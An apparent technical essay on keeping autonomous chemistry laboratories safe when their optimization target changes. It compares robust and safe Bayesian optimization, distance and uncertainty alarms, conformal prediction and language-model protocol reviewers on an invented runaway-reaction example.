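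*AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that checks liquid-handling robots for failures that produce no error message but corrupt the data used for every later choice. It cites A-Lab's reported success with 41 of 58 target compounds as a reminder that a completed run is not necessarily a successful experiment. Sisson notes that the journal later corrected A-Lab's 2023 paper, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A count of completed runs would not have revealed either problem.

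Because of random error, an algorithm that picks the best reading will also usually pick one that is too high. Suppose 40 settings all have a true selectivity of 90%, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 40 readings will be about 94% on average. Repeating the winning run a few times corrects this, because the repeats will average about 90%. Repeats do not correct errors caused by a hidden peak or a detection limit, which are the same every time.

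Before switching targets, the chemists could add known small amounts of the by-product to samples from the new region and check that the instrument detects them. They could also confirm the best results with a second method. The old records need the same check, because selectivities recalculated from earlier runs are only as accurate as the original by-product measurements.

### Targets that tolerate imprecise equipment

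A setting can also score well because the equipment happened to hit it exactly. Dispensers and thermostats are never perfectly accurate, and a new target may have its best score in a narrow region that the laboratory cannot reach reliably. Aldeghi, Häse and colleagues (2021), in *Golem*, developed an early method for avoiding such settings. They replace the score f(*x*) with its average over the errors that the equipment is likely to make:

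g(*x*) = E[f(*x* + δ)],

where δ is the random difference between the requested settings and the actual ones.

Golem calculates this average with a regression tree, a model that divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts one score for each. For a requested setting, Golem multiplies each box's score by the probability that the actual setting falls in that box, then adds the results.

For example, suppose the score is 95 within 1 °C of 20 °C, 88 within 5 °C of 45 °C, and 60 everywhere else. The thermostat's error has a standard deviation of 2 °C.

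| Requested temperature | Score if exact | Chance of staying in the good region | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 95 | 38% | 73 |
| 45 °C | 88 | 99% | 88 |

An ordinary optimizer would select 20 °C, while Golem would select 45 °C. A stricter method rates each setting by the worst score near it, but Aldeghi and colleagues point out that this can lead to poor average performance.

Golem works with any method of choosing experiments and can rescore experiments a laboratory has already done. Operators could therefore use it before changing the target to check whether the predicted optimum is broad enough for their equipment. Aldeghi and colleagues tested it on mathematical functions and on the calibration of a chromatography protocol with deliberately noisy conditions.

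Golem needs a realistic estimate of the equipment's errors, and a thermostat that was accurate at 45 °C may be less accurate at 5 °C. Golem also averages only the score it receives. If a blocked tube or a dropped vial does not lower that score, it will not steer the laboratory away from settings where such failures are common.

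## Whether the laboratory can tell that it has left tested conditions

Reviewers can confine a new campaign to regions they have assessed, but they may set the boundaries wrongly, and nobody is watching when the laboratory runs at night. It would be safer if the software could detect an unfamiliar or dangerous setting and stop. Fixed limits and barrier functions cannot do this alone, since they only check the laboratory's state against limits that people chose beforehand. Several other methods use the laboratory's own results, or chemical knowledge encoded in a language model, to assess an experiment before it runs.

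### How SafeOpt enlarges a set of safe experiments

Sui and colleagues introduced the algorithm SafeOpt in 2015 for problems in which every trial during the search has to be safe. SafeOpt originally used the optimization target as the safety measure too. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two because a good score and safe behaviour can conflict. For example, a robot controller that reacts strongly may follow its path closely on average and still overshoot.

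In the invented laboratory, the safety quantity could be the margin

g(*x*) = 100 − T_fail(*x*),

where T_fail is the temperature in °C that the mixture would reach if the cooling failed, and 100 °C is the limit suggested earlier. A setting is safe if g(*x*) is zero or more. The laboratory would have to estimate g in every run from its heat measurements. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. **Start from known safe settings.** The chemists supply at least one, such as 45 °C and 1.0 mol/L.
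2. **Model the margin.** The software fits a surrogate model to g, separate from its model of the target, and calculates a cautious lower bound, ℓ(*x*) = μ(*x*) − βσ(*x*). The number β fixes how cautious the bound is.
3. **Extend the safe set.** A new setting *x*′ joins the set if ℓ(*x*) − L·d(*x*, *x*′) ≥ 0 for some setting *x* already in it. Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the steepest rate at which the margin can change.
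4. **Choose an experiment inside the set.** The candidates are settings that might have the best score and settings that might show more of the space to be safe. The software runs the candidate with the most uncertain outcome.
5. **Update both models** and return to the second step.

Suppose a run at 5 °C and 1.0 mol/L gives a cooling-failure temperature of 63 °C, with an error of up to 2 °C. Accumulation cannot exceed 100%, so if a higher concentration does not slow the reaction, each extra mol/L can raise that temperature by at most 83 °C. The chemists therefore set L to 83. For simplicity, the software uses the measured margin minus the 2 °C error as its lower bound, and each run uses the highest concentration the software permits.

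| Concentration (mol/L) | Temperature after cooling failure (°C) | Margin after allowing for error (°C) | Next permitted concentration (mol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 63 | 35 | 1.42 |
| 1.42 | 88 | 10 | 1.54 |
| 1.54 | 95 | 3 | 1.58 |

The steps shrink as the laboratory approaches the true limit of 1.63 mol/L, and it never reaches 3.0 mol/L.

### What a new target does to the safe set

The target affects only the choice of experiment in the fourth step. If the owners replace yield with selectivity and solvent cost, the software still permits exactly the same settings. It may run more experiments near the edge of the safe set, because it has a new quantity to learn, but it stays inside the set. This is the best technical support for the permissive position, because here the limits come from measurements of the hazard.

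However, the target and safety models are not always fully separate. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow them to share information when the target and a safety quantity vary together. If the old yield measurements helped predict the margin, deleting them along with the yield target would change the safe set. The operators can avoid this by keeping those measurements in the safety model.

A larger problem arises if the old target was also the safety measure. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' first experiment, a small four-rotor drone learned to make a one-metre change of position, and the only safety condition was that its performance must not fall far below that of the starting controller. Its performance never fell below this threshold in 30 trials. But the performance score was a weighted sum of errors in position, speed, tilt and rotation, plus the control effort, so changing the weights would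 also have changed which controllers counted as safe.

In the invented laboratory, the run that stops early has a yield of 60% and a selectivity of about 97%. If the software accepts any setting that scores above 70%, it rejects this run's setting when the target is yield but accepts it when the target is selectivity, even though the same unreacted A and B remain in the vessel.

SafeOpt also cannot protect against a hazard that nobody measures, such as unreacted reagents in the waste bottle. If the chemists add a model for the waste, the model starts with no data and no known safe settings. For a related case, Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a method that can carry knowledge from one task to another, but it requires at least one known safe setting for each task. If a task has none, the software can stop and prompt an expert for input.

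### The gap between the guarantee and practice

SafeOpt's guarantee holds with a chosen high probability if the lower bounds are valid. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how people set those bounds. The theory's formula for β often produces bounds so cautious that the algorithm cannot explore. Every implementation the researchers knew of had instead used a rule of thumb, such as β = 2, which voids the guarantee.

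They tested the consequences on an artificial function that met the theory's other assumptions. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times from random safe starting points.

| How the software set β | Runs with at least one unsafe experiment |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| By formula, with the correct bound on the function's variation | 0 |
| By formula, with that bound too low | 1,338 |

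The formula was supposed to keep unsafe runs below 1%, or 100 in 10,000. It needs an upper bound on the function's norm, a single number for how strongly the function varies under the model's assumptions. It failed in the last row because Fiedler and colleagues set that bound to a quarter of the true norm. They know of no way to derive a valid bound from what users know in practice, and an overly cautious guess can stop the search.

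Their alternative, LoSBO, builds the safe set from a maximum slope L and a maximum measurement error, as in the example above. If both numbers are right, every experiment is safe, even if the surrogate model is wrong. Operators can then adjust β to improve the search without affecting safety.

The slope L still has to be right everywhere the laboratory might go. At 45 °C, where the invented laboratory built its record, each extra mol/L adds only about 8 °C to the cooling-failure temperature, so L = 10 would look more than high enough. At 5 °C, each extra mol/L actually adds 58 °C. With L = 10, the run at 5 °C and 1.0 mol/L would leave a margin of 35 − 2 × 10, or 15 °C, at 3.0 mol/L, so the software would immediately permit the run that could reach 180 °C. Under the yield target this mistake might never have mattered, because the laboratory seldom ran cold experiments. Fiedler and colleagues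 reject estimating L during the search for a similar reason: the experiments that supply the estimate already have to be safe.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats that nobody can currently ensure the safety of these algorithms in practice while they rely on a bound on the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that the slope and the noise are also unknown, and proposes a method, with a proof of safety, that estimates the norm from data. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the guarantees to other kinds of measurement noise and criticizes the continued use of fixed values of β. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives its bounds differently but still needs a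 safe starting point and further assumptions.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) uses a reactor's maximum temperature as its example of a safety constraint. It concludes that safety still depends heavily on the model's settings, which many research groups fix in advance, although it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function. Chemists may be better placed than robot engineers to choose them, because a heat balance can supply a slope such as 83 °C per mol/L, but they have no equally simple bound for a process they do not understand.

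### Failures that a laboratory can afford to learn from

*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and Zou, 2025) develops and compares strategies for self-driving laboratories when it is not known beforehand which experiments are feasible. The software learns from past failures to predict whether a new experiment will work, then weighs that prediction against the expected score. The test problems included a search for halide perovskites, a class of crystalline materials, in which some candidates are unstable, and a search for drug molecules, in which chemists might be unable to make some candidates.

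Infeasible here means that the laboratory gets no usable result. The Atlas software library contains these strategies, and its documentation, *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints*, gives the example of a failed synthesis with no yield to measure. The simplest treatment is to record a bad score for such a run. A laboratory can tolerate some of these failures because they only waste time and material. If it accepts any experiment with at least a 90% chance of success, a campaign of 40 runs could have four failures on average, which could destroy the laboratory if they were runaway reactions instead of failed syntheses.

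The consequences of crossing a constraint also affect where the algorithm should search. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* reports that the best design lay on the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs in every real-world benchmark problem it analysed, and recommends searching near that boundary. This makes sense when crossing the boundary only wastes an experiment, but if the boundary separates a controlled reaction from a runaway one, the same search repeatedly brings the laboratory close to an accident.

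*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes safe optimization as the more conservative approach because it allows only experiments that the model predicts, with high confidence, to be safe. Xu and colleagues class both approaches as computational methods that still need qualified sample preparation and measurement when used on real apparatus.

Learning from failures could even give the wrong answer in the invented laboratory. Its record includes six cold, concentrated runs that all succeeded because the cooling never failed. Software that learned feasibility from this record would count those runs as evidence that cold, concentrated conditions are feasible. It could learn to avoid mixtures that block a tube, but it would not learn about the stored heat until an accident happened.

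### Distance and uncertainty

A distance check compares a proposed setting with past runs and pauses the laboratory if the setting is too far from them. The software first divides each setting by the width of its permitted range, because otherwise a change of 40 °C would count for far more than a change of 2 mol/L. The following distances are measured from the invented laboratory's usual 45 °C and 1.0 mol/L, with the feed and amount of B unchanged.

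| Proposed run | Distance | Temperature after cooling failure (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C, 1.0 mol/L | 0.67 | 63 |
| 5 °C, 0.5 mol/L | 0.70 | 34 |
| 45 °C, 3.0 mol/L | 0.80 | 70 |
| 5 °C, 3.0 mol/L | 1.04 | 180 |

A threshold of 0.5 would stop all four runs, although only the last is dangerous. The second is less hazardous than the usual conditions, yet it is less familiar than the first. Distance measures only how unfamiliar a setting is, so someone still has to assess the hazard after an alarm.

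Whether the software raises an alarm depends on how it does the check. If it checks each setting separately, it may find that the laboratory has worked at 5 °C and at 3.0 mol/L, but miss that it has hardly ever done both at once. If it measures the distance to the nearest run, one of the six cold, concentrated runs is enough to prevent an alarm. The distance to the tenth-nearest run would still be about 1, because the laboratory has only six runs under those conditions.

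Alternatively, the software can use the surrogate model's uncertainty. This uncertainty grows with distance from the data, at a rate that depends on the model's length scale. In the simple one-run model used earlier, the uncertainty at a distance of 1.04 is 9.9 points if the length scale is half a range, but only 2.1 points if it is five ranges. An alarm set at 5 points would sound only in the first case. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their length scales before the experiments began, because fitting them to data the algorithm has chosen can give misleading bounds.

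A change of target can disable this alarm. If the new target is only the cost of solvent, reagent and equipment time, the software can calculate it exactly from the settings. The model then has almost no uncertainty, even in regions where the laboratory has never run an experiment. Operators should base the alarm on a model of a safety quantity or on distance from tested conditions, so that it does not depend on the target.

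### Conformal prediction when the algorithm chooses its own data

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set an interval around its next prediction. Suppose the chemists fit a model of the cooling-failure temperature to separate data, then compare its predictions with the results of the 600 clean runs. For a 90% interval, they sort the 600 errors by size and take the 541st smallest, because 0.9 × 601 is 540.9, which rounds up to 541. If that error is 4 °C, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 4 °C.

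The interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever the model, provided the new run and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the runs would have been equally likely. An optimizer breaks this condition because it uses the old results to choose the next run. A model that added the separate effects of cold and concentration would predict about 80 °C for the cold, concentrated run. The interval would be 76 to 84 °C, but the true value is 180 °C.

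Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) extended the method to designs that an algorithm chooses from its own training data. They weight past errors by their relevance to the new design and account for the past data's influence on which design was chosen. The guarantee then holds for any prediction model, provided that the original data were independent draws from a known distribution, the relation between design and result has not changed, and the software can calculate how likely the algorithm was to choose each design. An optimizer that always picks the top-scoring setting would have to add some randomness to its choices. In tests on protein design, aiming for higher predicted performance produced wider intervals, reflecting the greater uncertainty of predictions further from the data.

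The invented laboratory's reliability record illustrates the effect if we simplify by treating the new operating profile as fixed. As before, each of the six cold, concentrated runs has a weight of 80, and the weights of all 600 runs add up to 600. The proposed cold run adds another 80, so it makes up 80/680, or 12%, of the total. Its error is unknown, and a 90% interval has a finite upper end only if the unknown error carries no more than 10% of the weight. This interval therefore has no finite upper end, and the laboratory should treat that result as a reason to stop.

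Even a valid interval limits only how often predictions fail on average across many designs, so the errors could all fall in the most dangerous region. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) combines conformal prediction with safe optimization to hold violations to a rate that the user specifies. Its setting resembles a medical trial, in which a new treatment must not be worse than standard care. At a rate of 5%, a campaign of 40 experiments could average two violations. This may be acceptable for impure products, but not for runaway reactions.

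### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a whole protocol before anything runs and may recognize a hazard that the laboratory has no sensor for. How well this works depends on what the designers ask the model to check. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World reports that the software sends the draft back to a language model with a checklist, and can repeat this until it finds no more errors. The checklist covers units, transfers between plates, timing, plate layout, solvents and how the protocol lists its chemicals.

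None of those items concerns heat, gas or decomposition. Like the checks in Liu and colleagues' system, they are meant to ensure that the instrument carries out a valid instruction. A run at 5 °C and 3.0 mol/L with correct units and a correct plate layout could pass all of them. Checks guided by a list improved the procedure, while open-ended checks were better at finding wrong chemical amounts. An open-ended check might therefore notice an unusual concentration, but here the concentration is intended and within the limits.

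The PNNL team tested 20 versions of the system, ten times each, on five experiments that ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis on several plates. The robot fully carried out two of the five. Even an expert working with AutoLabs missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands. Omitting stirring could be serious in the invented laboratory because B may accumulate in a poorly mixed vessel. AutoLabs includes human review before execution as a safeguard, but the reviewer may also overlook errors that the software misses.

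LabSafety Bench measures safety knowledge more directly, with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. In its published evaluation of 19 models, none exceeded 70% on identifying hazards. *Safe-SDL* also reports significant safety failures on this benchmark and concludes that laboratories need safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgment. Current models may score higher, but a good average score would not show whether a model can distinguish between two protocols that use the same reagents and differ only in temperature and concentration. Neither LabSafety Bench nor the AutoLabs experiments were designed to test this.

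Approvers could run such a test themselves by giving the reviewer the four runs from the earlier comparison: one under the usual conditions, one colder, one more concentrated, and one both colder and more concentrated. A useful reviewer would consistently pass the first three and stop the last when asked several times. Approvers could run the same test on El Agente Seguro, a language-model safety reviewer that Kang and colleagues presented in June 2026. A model cannot determine the reaction's rate from the protocol alone, so the best response to the last run might be to request calorimetry.

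### The cold, concentrated corner

The table applies these methods to the run at 5 °C and 3.0 mol/L. No known experiment compares the methods on such a case, so the results follow from the published rules and the invented numbers.

| Method | Would it stop the run? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt-type safe set, L = 83 | Yes; it permits only about 1.6 mol/L at 5 °C | The laboratory can measure accumulated heat |
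| The same safe set, L = 10 | No | The slope came from the old runs |
| Learning from failures | Probably not | The six earlier runs there succeeded |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest run | Yes, along with some harmless runs | The software scales the settings sensibly |
| Uncertainty of the target model | Possibly for selectivity; no for material cost | The length scale is realistic |
| Ordinary conformal interval | No | It assumes that new runs resemble old ones |
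| Weighted conformal interval | Yes, if operators treat an unlimited interval as a stop | The software knows how likely each choice was |
| AutoLabs' checklist | Probably not | The instructions are correct |
| Language model asked about hazards | Unknown | Nobody has tested it on this distinction |

The distance check and the safe set would work well together. The distance check works without knowledge of the reaction, so it can pause the laboratory in any unfamiliar region. A chemist can then decide which hazards to measure there. With a measured margin and a slope based on chemistry, the safe set can let the laboratory move into the region in small steps without a review of every run. If the reaction also gives off gas, the chemists have to add a second margin for the vent.
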